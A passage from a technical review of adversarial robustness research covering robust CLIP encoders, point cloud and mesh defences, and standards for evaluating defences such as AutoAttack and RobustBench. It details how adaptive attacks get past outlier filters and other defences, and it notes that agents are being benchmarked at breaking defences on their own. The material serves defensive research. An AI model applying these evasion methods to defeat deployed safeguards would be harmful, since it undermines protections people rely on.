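Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest a different reason for the difficulty. If the images that a network classifies as "cat" fill nearly the whole space of possible images, every picture of a dog has one close by. They started from random noise and changed it until a network was at least 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while real images of a class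 varied in only about 10 to 20.

Among 18 networks, those with fewer dimensions were more robust, as this explanation predicts. The correlation doesn't prove that the extra dimensions cause the weakness, since adversarial training could change both. Even the most robust networks accepted a far wider range of images than people would.

### Robust vision-language encoders

Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, so a robust version could protect several models at once. Training one from scratch takes a lot of compute. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) credits TeCoA (2023) as the first method to adapt the existing encoder with adversarial training instead. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) distinguishes this approach from learning prompts that help CLIP label attacked images, and from defences that act only when the model is in use.

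FARE, a method from 2024, doesn't need labels. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) explains that it trains the encoder to keep the embedding of an attacked image close to that of the clean one:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $f_0$ is the original encoder and $f_\theta$ is the new one. Because the embeddings stay similar, a defender can put the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the language part. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tests robust encoders this way on captioning pictures and answering questions about them.

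This takes far less compute than setting a record on CIFAR-10. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) applied FARE to a model with a 20-billion-parameter language component, using four H100 chips and 9,000 training steps of 24 images each. The total was 216,000 images, compared with the 500 million that Bartoldson and colleagues used. But it tested attacks on only 200 images, so even with repeated runs, the result may depend on which images were chosen.

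Recent work mainly tries to recover accuracy lost on clean images or protect more of the model. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* keeps the training data and objective closer to CIP's original ones, and reports better accuracy on clean images and robustness that transfers better to new tasks. *Robustness in Both Domains* adds a robust text encoder. When attackers altered the text, this raised search recall by an average of 10 points over ordinary CLIP. These papers test different models and tasks, so there is no single best score to compare with those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

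### How the surveys treat defences

Li and colleagues mention defences mainly as obstacles to attacks, and refer readers to reviews by Miller and colleagues and by Machado and colleagues for the defender's side. Defenders can still use their survey to find the strong attacks that adversarial training needs, but not to choose between defences.

Akhtar and colleagues give defences a full section, with certified defences as a separate group. The section is a good guide to the range of ideas up to 2021, but it often repeats inventors' claims without comparing results under the same attack. For example, it describes k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, as a way to secure models against gradient attacks. RobustBench lists that defence's robust accuracy as 7.40%. The attacks that lowered it to this level included Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and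 so isn't affected when a defence hides them.

In 2020, Serban and colleagues graded adversarial training and certified defences above cleaning and detection, and their grades are still a good guide for choosing between families of defences. *Adversarial Training* (2024) surveys only that one family, so it suits readers who have already chosen it.

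## Which defences for point clouds and meshes have held up?

Outlier filters and other clean-up steps protect point cloud classifiers well against attackers who ignore them, but attackers who plan for them nearly always get through. Adversarial training scores lower, but its scores are easier to trust because the attacks used to test it target the trained network itself. PointGuard comes with a proof that covers large changes to a few points but not small changes to all of them. Defences from 2025 and 2026 score much higher, but their papers report no tests against attacks designed to break them.

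### Removing points

The simplest defence is random sampling, in which the defender deletes points at random and classifies the rest. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested this in *DUP-Net* by deleting 500 of 1,024 points. The object usually stays recognisable, but an attack that relies on particular points loses about half of them. PointNet's accuracy rose from 0.7% to 64.7% on clouds from the point-shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues, but fell from 88.3% to 83.0% on clean clouds. Researchers still test attacks with the same setting, as in *APC* (2026).

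Statistical outlier removal chooses which points to delete:

1. For each point $i$, it calculates the average distance $d_i$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours.
2. It calculates the mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these distances over the whole cloud.
3. It keeps only the points with $d_i < \bar d + \alpha\sigma$.

Zhou and colleagues used $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 1.1$. Suppose a cloud has ten points, nine with a neighbour distance of 0.10 and one with 0.60. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.15, so the threshold is 0.15 + 1.1 × 0.15 = 0.315 and the filter deletes the outlier. If instead five points have a distance of 0.10 and five have 0.20, the mean is still 0.15, but the standard deviation is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.205, so the filter deletes nothing.

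An attacker can therefore get past the filter by moving many points slightly, because the distances of the moved points raise the threshold meant to catch them. If every point has one of two distances, the filter deletes none of the points with the larger distance once they make up more than about 45% of the cloud, however large that distance is.

### Rebuilding the object

Removing outliers can't restore points that an attacker has dropped from a cloud. DUP-Net therefore follows outlier removal with PU-Net, a network trained to turn a sparse cloud into a denser, more even one. In the ModelNet40 tests, PU-Net produced 2,048 points, which went to the classifier. The table shows PointNet's accuracy with each defence.

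| Attack | No defence | Random sampling | Outlier removal | PU-Net only | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 86.3% |
| Shifting points (ℓ2) | 0.7% | 64.7% | 81.4% | 23.9% | 84.5% |
| Adding points (Hausdorff) | 12.7% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 62.7% |
| Adding three clusters | 0.7% | 92.0% | – | – | 87.6% |
| Dropping 200 points | 39.1% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 48.1% | 43.7% |

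Outlier removal provides most of the protection against shifted points. It slightly worsens results against dropped points because it deletes more of the object, and PU-Net works better without it. Random sampling beats DUP-Net on clusters, probably because points in a compact cluster have close neighbours and so don't look like outliers. The 92.0% accuracy is higher than the accuracy on clean clouds, so the attacked shapes were probably easier to classify. Xiang and colleagues took their attacked shapes from the ten largest classes.

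DUP-Net can also lower accuracy. Shifted clouds made to fool PointNet rarely fool other models, and DGCNN classified 91.2% of them correctly without any defence but only 40.7% with DUP-Net. Zhou and colleagues concluded that their defence is only suitable against white-box attacks, but a defender seldom knows which kind of attack to expect.

IF-Defense, by Wu and colleagues, rebuilds the surface instead of filling in points. A network estimates whether a position in space is inside or outside the object, and the surface is the boundary between the two. The defence then moves the points to reduce two losses, which Liu and Hu (2021) call geometry-aware and distribution-aware in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*. The geometry-aware loss pulls points towards the estimated surface, and the distribution-aware loss spreads them evenly over it. But the network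 estimates the surface from the altered cloud, so a smooth bulge added by the attack may remain as part of the object.

Diffusion cleaning works as it does for images, except that the defender adds noise to the points' coordinates and uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary shapes. PointDP is the best-known version for point clouds.

### A vote with a guarantee

PointGuard classifies many small random subsets of a cloud and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the cloud has $n$ points, each subset has $k$ points, and the attacker shifts $r$ points. A subset with none of the shifted points gets the same label as before. In the worst case, every other subset switches from the winning class to the runner-up. If these classes had shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the original vote, the answer can't change as long as

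$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left(1 - \binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right)$$

The ratio of the two binomial coefficients is the probability that a subset avoids all the shifted points. For example, with 1,024 points, subsets of 16 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the attacker can move any 31 points, about 3% of the cloud, as far as they like without changing the answer. Smaller subsets avoid the shifted points more often, but they contain less of the object, which lowers accuracy. As with randomised smoothing, the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.

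The guarantee holds as long as the attacker alters no more than a set number of points. The most common gradient attacks exceed that limit because they move all 1,024 points, each by a tiny amount.

### Attacks that plan for the defence

Zhou and colleagues tested DUP-Net against attackers who had full access to PointNet but did not know about the filter. Zhou's team expected the defence to be hard to bypass because outlier removal has no useful gradient. Sun, Koenig and colleagues bypassed it in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020), using a version of the substitute gradient that had already defeated cleaning defences for images. At each step, they ran the filter, noted which points it kept, and treated that choice as fixed, so the gradient could pass through PU-Net to the remaining points.

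| Attack | DUP-Net's accuracy | Average ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner attack on PointNet alone | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack on PU-Net and PointNet | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack on the whole defence | 0.0% | 1.62 |

The successful attack needed about twice as large a change, which suggests that the filter at least makes attacks more visible. But Sun and colleagues also ran what they call a naive PGD attack, which reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% while moving each coordinate by at most 0.01. Over 3,072 coordinates, that limit allows an ℓ2 change of at most 0.55. PGD's task was easier because it was untargeted, while the Carlini-Wagner attack was targeted. Even so, small shifts spread over the whole cloud got past the filter, as in the example with ten points.

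They also attacked GvG-PointNet++, which tries to detect altered parts of an object. Each local region predicts where the centre of the object is, and the network ignores regions whose prediction is more than 0.08 from the true centre. Earlier tests had maximised only the classification loss, and the step that ignores regions blocked part of the gradient. Sun and colleagues maximised

$$L_{adv} = L_{class} - \beta\,L_{gather}$$

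where $L_{gather}$ measures the error in the predicted centres. This attack keeps the predictions accurate while the label changes, so the network goes on using the altered regions. A second attack does the opposite and maximises $L_{gather}$ alone, so that the network ignores nearly everything. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.08, the two attacks reduced accuracy to 7.5% and 8.5%, compared with 25.2% for the original test.

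The 100% attack success in Sun and colleagues' summary holds for GvG-PointNet++ only with larger perturbation budgets. The second attack reduced accuracy to zero when each coordinate could move by 0.05, but with a limit of 0.01 the network still classified 17.9% of clouds correctly.

*Efficient Joint Gradient Based Attack Against SOR Defense* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2020) built outlier removal into an attack called JGBA. The attack combines the classifier's loss on the altered cloud with its loss on the filtered cloud, so each step works against both versions. It replaces the filter with a linear approximation when calculating gradients. JGBA also limits each point's movement separately, which avoids stray points that the filter would delete.

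Attackers can also evade the filter without calculating its gradient. The attack in *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) adds points within 0.025 or 0.05 of the surface, where they have close neighbours. It did better against outlier removal than the other attacks in the comparison. The filter was harder to evade when the attacker added only a few points, because so few points barely changed its threshold.

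*Robust Structured Declarative Classifiers for 3D Point Clouds* (2022) reports perfect results against JGBA and FGSM for a classifier in which one layer's output is the solution to an optimisation problem. But when attacks on this classifier succeeded, random search had usually contributed more than gradient steps. Gradients normally guide an attack much better than random guesses, so this suggests that the defence hides its gradients. JGBA's failure is therefore weak evidence that adversarial examples are rare for this model.

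### Adversarial training and pooling

Sun and colleagues turned to adversarial training because it doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker. They trained PointNet on examples from a seven-step PGD attack that could move each coordinate by up to 0.05, then tested it against a 200-step version. With its usual max-pooling, the network classified only 16.1% of the attacked clouds correctly. They suspected the pooling step was the cause and tried several replacements.

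| Pooling | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| FSPool | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

With max-pooling, each feature takes its value from one of 1,024 points, so each training step ignores the other 1,023 values of that feature. A few extreme values hardly affect the median, but using it also slows down the attack during training, so the network trains on examples that are too weak. Summing uses every point but weights them all equally, which makes it harder for the network to tell shapes apart.

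Sun and colleagues designed DeepSym, which, like FSPool and SoftPool, begins by sorting. Suppose three points have values of 5, 2 and 3 for some feature. Max-pooling keeps only the 5. DeepSym sorts the values into 5, 3, 2 and passes the list to a small network, which learns to combine them into one number. The order of the points doesn't affect the result, because the sorted list is the same. If the network learned to weight the values by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result would be 3.8, and an attacker who raised the 5 to 6 would change it by 0.5, compared with 1 under max-pooling.

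Their best result on ModelNet40 was 47.0%, compared with 18.5% for max-pooling in the same test. To get it, they trained with a stronger 20-step attack and stopped rotating the training objects at random, which made the task easier. A network trained without tilted objects is probably more vulnerable to rotation attacks, which the test did not include.

There is some evidence that DeepSym doesn't hide its gradients. Three black-box attacks with 2,000 queries each left accuracy above 72%, while two iterative gradient attacks reduced it to 52.5% and 55.4%. If the gradients were misleading, the black-box attacks would probably have done better relative to the gradient attacks.

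Protection against one attack doesn't always extend to others. After Liu and colleagues trained PointNet on a one-step attack, its error rate under a ten-step version fell from 74.2% to 37.1%. Under a variant that moves every point equally far, the error rate fell only from 64.5% to 59.1%.

More recent tests give conflicting results on whether adversarial training helps. In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025; a different team from the inventors of SI-Adv) fine-tuned an already trained PointNet on adversarial examples. Its average accuracy under five attacks fell from 39.5% to 25.3%. In *Beyond Defenses*, Alonso, Li and Li (2026) used adversarial examples throughout training, and average accuracy under eight attacks rose from 37.9% to 44.2% for PointNet and from 45.6% to 66.0% for DGCNN. Differences in training and in the choice of attacks could both explain the conflict.

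Broader training data may help. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) combines training on several types of attack with other techniques, and reports an average accuracy of 83.45%. PointCutMix replaces some of the points in one training object with points from another, and uses no adversarial examples. Liu and Hu train the network to give clean and attacked clouds of the same class similar internal features. They argue that a clean-up step has little to correct when an attack barely changes the shape.

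### Are point clouds easier to defend than images?

In 2019, Liu and colleagues found that two simple filters defended point clouds better than adversarial training did. In their tests on 16 distinctive classes, removing outliers cut the error rate under a ten-step attack from 74.2% to 16.2%, and deleting the 100 points with the largest gradients cut it to 19.9%. The filters raised the error rate on clean clouds by only 2.6 and 0.7 percentage points, respectively.

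They gave three reasons. First, points on a real surface have close neighbours, so strays are suspicious. Second, defenders can delete points without destroying the shape, whereas deleting pixels leaves holes in a picture. Third, max-pooling gives many points no gradient, so gradient attacks leave them unchanged, and the network can use them after the filter deletes the altered points.

Naderi and Bajić suggest the opposite in their survey, arguing that changes to a point cloud may be harder to find and remove than changes to an image, and less obvious to people, who are more used to images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud* (2022) adds that attackers can add and delete points as well as move them, so a defence against one type of change may not stop another. It also notes that adaptive attacks easily bypass existing defences.

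Some of these arguments are weak. Naderi and Bajić write that adversarial examples are easier to make in 2D because the input space is smaller, but a cloud of 1,024 points has exactly as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, and most photographs have far more. Liu and colleagues did not test any image models, so their comparison with images relies on other people's results. None of the attacks they describe was designed to account for the filters.

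The later attacks on filters are strong evidence against the claim that point clouds are easier to defend than images. Stray points are easy to remove, but attackers don't need them. Against an attacker who avoids them, outlier removal works no better than most cleaning defences for images. These results don't show that point clouds are harder to defend either. Adversarially trained networks reach 47.0% on ModelNet40 and 73.71% on CIFAR-10, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the first comes from a much smaller network, with four times as many classes and a different kind of budget.

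### Two recent defences

3D-ANC is based on the idea that attacks are easy when a network's features for different classes overlap. In an ordinary classifier, the last layer learns one direction for each class and picks the class whose direction best matches the object's features. 3D-ANC fixes the angles between these directions in advance to spread the directions as far apart as possible. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, so the angle is 120° for three classes and about 91.5° for the 40 classes of ModelNet40.

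During training, the set of directions can rotate as a whole, but the angles between them stay fixed. An extra loss pulls each object's features towards the average for its class and pushes them away from the nearest other class. 3D-ANC also removes outliers before classification.

With this defence, DGCNN's average accuracy under five attacks rose from 27.2% to 80.9%, while diffusion cleaning, the next best defence, reached 46.9%. Its accuracy on clean clouds also rose slightly, from 88.9% to 90.9%. Four attacks that try to preserve the object's shape gave more mixed results:

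| Attack on DGCNN | No defence | Outlier removal | Diffusion cleaning | PointCutMix | 3D-ANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 12.5% | 17.5% | 47.3% | 38.3% | 80.4% |
| GeoA³ | 4.8% | 24.3% | 61.4% | 53.8% | 31.9% |
| SI-Adv | 2.5% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| HiT | 70.1% | 73.8% | 72.5% | 65.6% | 78.5% |
| Average | 22.5% | 30.5% | 48.7% | 49.9% | 54.8% |

3D-ANC leads by a wide margin under the KNN attack, which penalises points that stray from their neighbours. Under GeoA³, which is also designed to preserve curvature, diffusion cleaning does almost twice as well as 3D-ANC. An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so 3D-ANC's lowest score, 28.4% under SI-Adv, is a better guide to its robustness than its average of 80.9%. Every other defence that Huang and colleagues tested on DGCNN had an even lower minimum score.

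Some of the figures for diffusion cleaning may be wrong. Under the KNN and SI-Adv attacks, it has the same scores on DGCNN as on PCT, a network with a very different design, and so does DUP-Net. Four such matches suggest a copying error. The GeoA³ scores differ between the networks, so the comparison of 31.9% with 61.4% is probably sound.

Huang and colleagues report no adaptive attack. An obvious one would push an object's features away from the direction of its own class and towards that of another, while accounting for the outlier filter as JGBA does.

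Alonso and colleagues take a different approach, which they call manifold-aligned point recognition (MAPR). They suspect that networks react too strongly to changes that leave the shape of a surface almost the same, such as uneven sampling. MAPR gives the network 17 extra numbers for each point, which describe the curvature and the arrangement of nearby points. During training, it also makes a second copy $X'$ of each cloud $X$ with a small random rotation and some noise, and adds the loss

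$$L_{cons} = \frac{D(p,q)}{\|\Phi(X)-\Phi(X')\|^2 + \xi}$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the predictions $p$ and $q$ for the two copies, $\Phi$ is the list of extra numbers, and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The loss is large when a small change in geometry produces a large change in the predictions. MAPR needs no adversarial examples, and training takes about half as long as adversarial training.

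The table shows results for three of the five networks, without outlier removal. The averages cover eight attacks, and the last column shows the result of a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit.

| Network and test data | Ordinary training, average | Adversarial training, average | MAPR, average | MAPR, ℓ∞ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++, ModelNet40 | 42.6% | 49.1% | 69.9% | 61.8% |
| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 45.6% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50.2% |
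| PointMLP, ModelNet40 | 42.9% | 56.6% | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| PointNet++, ScanObjectNN | 23.3% | 28.0% | 37.5% | 16.1% |
| DGCNN, ScanObjectNN | 26.2% | 34.5% | 32.3% | 7.2% |
| PointMLP, ScanObjectNN | 26.6% | 33.0% | 38.6% | 6.2% |

Across all five networks, MAPR raised average accuracy by 20.0 points on ModelNet40 but by only 8.8 points on the real scans of ScanObjectNN. These averages include mild attacks that hardly affect an undefended network. Under PGD, two of the three networks classified fewer than 10% of real scans correctly. With outlier removal added, MAPR was less accurate than ordinary training for PointNet on real scans, averaging 31.3% compared with 33.8%.

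Alonso and colleagues report no adaptive attack either, but their ModelNet40 results suggest that one would be worth trying. Direct PGD attacks on ordinary versions of DGCNN and PointMLP did far more damage than attacks transferred from other networks, as expected. With MAPR, the transferred attacks did slightly more damage than the direct ones. This can happen when a defence makes its gradients less useful to an attacker. The results don't prove that MAPR does this, since the two attacks differ in other ways and direct attacks remained stronger on ScanObjectNN.

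### Meshes

Mesh defences have much less evidence behind them. Neither of the two main surveys reviews defences for networks that read meshes.

Filters for point clouds don't transfer easily to networks that process meshes. These filters delete stray points, which leaves the rest of the cloud intact, but deleting a vertex from a mesh tears a hole in the surface. Smoothing the mesh instead would flatten spikes, but most mesh attacks already penalise spikes, and smoothing also rounds off genuine corners and edges. The detector that Stolik and colleagues trained did no better than guessing on new classes. Adversarial training is a more natural candidate, since it needs only gradients with respect to the vertices, which white-box mesh attacks already calculate.

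If the classifier receives points sampled from a mesh, defenders can use any point cloud defence. But outlier removal is unlikely to help much, because points on a smooth bulge are about as close to their neighbours as points elsewhere on the object.

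## What counts as a sound test of robustness?

A robustness score depends on the attack as well as the model, so a high score can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. Researchers who work on image classifiers have developed rules that catch many cases where a weak attack makes a model look robust. Point cloud research has no equivalent rules, so its success rates are harder to compare.

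### Success rates in the surveys

Li and colleagues list one success rate for nearly every attack in their tables. They chose the best result of the hardest attack in each paper, preferring targeted attacks to untargeted ones and black-box attacks to white-box ones. But the best result usually comes from the most favourable dataset, victim model and perturbation budget, and the tables don't list any of these.

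Two rows from their table of 3D attacks show the problem:

| | 3DAdv (Xiang and colleagues) | AdvPC (Hamdi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the survey | 99% | 64.40% |
| Goal | One chosen wrong class | Any wrong class |
| Limit on the change | Penalty, no fixed budget | Fixed ℓ∞ budget |
| Main aim | Fool a known PointNet | Fool networks the attacker can't inspect |

3DAdv has the higher percentage but may not be the stronger attack. The other attack's 64.40% is probably a transfer rate, and the points that Xiang and colleagues shifted rarely fooled other networks. 3DAdv also has the advantage of no fixed budget.

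At least one success rate in the survey's table of image attacks is probably the accuracy that remained after the attack. The table lists 45.0% for DAA, an attack from 2019, and according to the survey's text, DAA reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained networks to 44.71%. The Carlini-Wagner attack has 100% in the same column, where a higher number is better for the attacker.

Naderi and Bajić's table lists five properties of each attack but no success rates. Omitting the rates avoids misleading readers about which attack is strongest, but the table doesn't help a defender choose attacks for a test.

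### What an attack can prove

For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the true robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an image counts only if the classifier is right for every allowed change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing $R(\epsilon)$ exactly is intractable in general. An attack tries only some of the changes, so it gives an upper bound. A certificate gives a lower bound, which is often far too low unless the defender trained the network for certification.

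How researchers combine the results of several attacks also matters. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on images 1 to 6 out of ten, and attack B fools it on images 5 to 8. Accuracy is 40% under A and 60% under B, an average of 50%. But an attacker who can try both succeeds on images 1 to 8, leaving an accuracy of 20%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends taking the worst result for each image, then averaging across images.

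### The rules for testing image defences

Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidelines because other researchers had quickly refuted most proposed defences. They ask defenders to state a precise threat model, since nobody can test a claim of robustness without one. They say the attacker should know how the defence works, and they see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of it. The defender may keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each input, but not the method itself.

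The guidelines include simple checks that can reveal a faulty attack:

- An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step.
- A larger budget should raise the success rate, and a very large one should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.
- An attack that uses gradients should nearly always beat one that doesn't. If it loses, the model is probably hiding its gradients.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate any further.

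When an attack has no limit on how much it can change the input, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the change instead of the success rate. By that standard, many of the 100% success rates in Li and colleagues' tables give little information. Carlini and colleagues also warn against judging a defence by whether it satisfies their whole checklist, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences fail some of them.

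Almost no defence papers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, but this did not make their evaluations reliable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

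A common fault was a loss function whose maximum is not a successful attack. For example, an attacker facing a classifier and a detector might maximise the classifier's loss minus the detector's suspicion score. An image with a loss of 10 and a suspicion of 5 scores 5, while one with a loss of 3 and a suspicion of 0 scores 3. The search selects the first image, which the detector catches, even if the second would have fooled both. More computation doesn't help, because the first image still scores higher.

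Tramèr and colleagues also found that combining a defence with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. If the defence obstructs the attack used during training, the network is trained on adversarial examples that are too weak.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing an attack by hand for every defence takes expertise and time. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a standard alternative that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in order:

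1. A version of PGD adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy.
2. The same search runs again with a loss based on the ratio below.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack searches at random, without gradients.

Each attack tries only the images that survived the previous ones, so the final score uses the worst result for each image. If $z$ is the list of logits and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third largest, the second attack tries to lower

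$$\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For logits of 6, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, this is 2/5, or 0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at 0.4. A defence therefore can't weaken this attack just by scaling up its logits, as defensive distillation does.

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model on its leaderboard at fixed budgets. For the two CIFAR datasets, these are 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence because no standard attack tests them reliably:

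- Some classifiers have zero gradients for most inputs, for example because they round the pixel values.
- Others make random choices, so their answer to the same image can change.
- A third group solves an optimisation problem for each input, which makes gradients very expensive or impossible to compute.

They accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard, and prefer that to listing defences with greatly exaggerated scores. The rules exclude diffusion purification, so we can't judge how well it works from its absence.

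### Objections to the standard

Fixed norm budgets describe real attackers poorly, since an attacker may rotate an image or cover part of an object. Carlini and colleagues agree that such budgets are highly limited, but argue that a precise budget makes claims testable and that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. The second argument is convincing for attackers who can edit the image file. It is less convincing for attackers who can only change an object in front of a camera, because they may be unable to produce the tiny pixel changes that fooled the model.

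Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, make the opposite complaint, that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong. They attacked ordinary networks and trained a simple detector to recognise altered images by their frequencies. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack all fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught all of AutoAttack's images but missed 53% of DeepFool's and 43% of Carlini-Wagner's. AutoAttack was even easier to detect on larger images.

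However, none of these attacks were designed to evade the detector, and Carlini and Wagner had already defeated ten detectors with attacks that were. AutoAttack only tests whether a successful change exists within the budget, so the change doesn't need to be hard to detect. If half the test images were clean, the detector's scores imply that it also wrongly flagged about 8% of the clean ones. The experiment shows that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect, but not that its robust accuracies are too low.

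A more serious objection is that defenders can overfit to a fixed set of attacks. MeanSparse, for example, gained up to two points under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under a better attack. Croce and colleagues anticipated this problem. Their software flags suspicious results, and the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found. But that column only helps if somebody designs a better attack. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers for this and received too few evaluations to stay up to date.

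Researchers can also test the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which runs many attacks on the same models under the same limits and plots accuracy against budget for each. It combines the lowest accuracy at each budget into a single curve and ranks attacks by how close their own curves come to it. This can expose a weak attack or a faulty implementation. But if every attack in the benchmark misses the same weakness, they can all rank well.

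Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, and Akhtar and colleagues repeat the advice to design them by hand. AI agents may change this. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures how well agents can break defences on their own.

Javier Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that newer problems in adversarial machine learning are harder to evaluate than the old ones. An image classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a vision-language model's description can be partly wrong, and papers differ on which descriptions they count as wrong. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for vision-language models. The RobustBench leaderboard covers only classifiers, so a high rank there is not evidence against this conclusion.

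### Why point clouds have no equivalent

The closest thing to RobustBench for point clouds is *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* ("Bag of Tricks", 2023). Ji, Wang and colleagues tested eight networks and several defences against 11 attacks on ModelNet40. The attacker could add 100 points, drop 200, or shift each coordinate by up to 0.16. The researchers ran the attacks on a separate PointNet, then gave the altered clouds to the other models.

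Their best defence removes outliers, rebuilds the surface, and uses a network trained on examples with added, dropped and shifted points. The 83.45% in their summary is its average over all eight networks, but it includes accuracy on clouds that nobody attacked. Without those, the average is 83.07%. The choice of attacks matters much more:

| Defence | Average in the paper | Carlini-Wagner shifting attack | PGD |
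|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.06% | 87.8% | 21.9% |
| Outlier removal | 75.19% | 87.5% | 25.2% |
| IF-Defense | 78.40% | 86.6% | 40.3% |
| Combined defence | 83.45% | 87.0% | 73.9% |

The last two columns are averages over the eight networks, calculated from the individual scores in the paper. With no defence, the shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues barely lowers accuracy from the 89.1% measured on clean clouds. Including such weak attacks raises the average for every defence and makes the differences between defences look smaller. Outlier removal raises the average by eight points, but accuracy under PGD by only three. Even the PGD column overstates robustness, because an attacker could choose the most effective of the 11 attacks for each object.

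Carlini criticised an earlier image benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging over attacks and for using excessively large changes. Both criticisms seem to apply here. If the clouds have the usual radius of 1, a limit of 0.16 per coordinate lets a point move by up to $0.16\sqrt{3}$, or 0.28, more than a quarter of the radius. The combined defence also trained on three of the 11 test attacks (PGD, point addition and point dropping).

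Ji and colleagues argue that their black-box setting is more realistic because attackers rarely have a model's parameters. That is a good reason to measure transfer, but their attackers also don't know which defence they face. Sun and colleagues had already reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to zero with an attack that took its filter into account, so the 83.45% is weak evidence of how the combined defence would do against a similar attack.

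Some of the scores may also be wrong. For four of the eight networks, the new training method without the other two components has the same accuracies as IF-Defense, to two decimal places, under the KNN and AdvPC attacks. These eight matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the ranking of the two defences is doubtful.

There is no better benchmark partly because researchers have no common budget. A single ℓ∞ limit can cover every digital change to an image, but point clouds need separate limits for shifted, added and dropped points. RobustBench's rules would also exclude many popular point cloud defences, because random sampling, PointGuard and diffusion cleaning make random choices and IF-Defense runs an optimisation on each input. A leaderboard that followed these rules would be more reliable but would leave out much of what researchers want to compare.

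Most results also come from a narrow set of models and data. Naderi and Bajić's table of victim models lists 37 works for PointNet but only one each for the newer PointMLP and Point Transformer. ModelNet40 is by far the most common dataset, while only five works used the real scans of ScanObjectNN. Results on ModelNet40's clean CAD models may not carry over to real scans. MAPR, for example, helped much less on ScanObjectNN than on ModelNet40.

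Digital attacks on point clouds may be easier in tests than in practice, because researchers normally sample the cloud down to 1,024 points first and then let the attacker edit the points that the model receives. If an attacker instead alters 100 points in a scan of 10,000, and the system then samples 1,024 at random, only about ten altered points reach the model. A test that includes this sampling step would show whether the attack still works.

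### LiDAR-SHIELD

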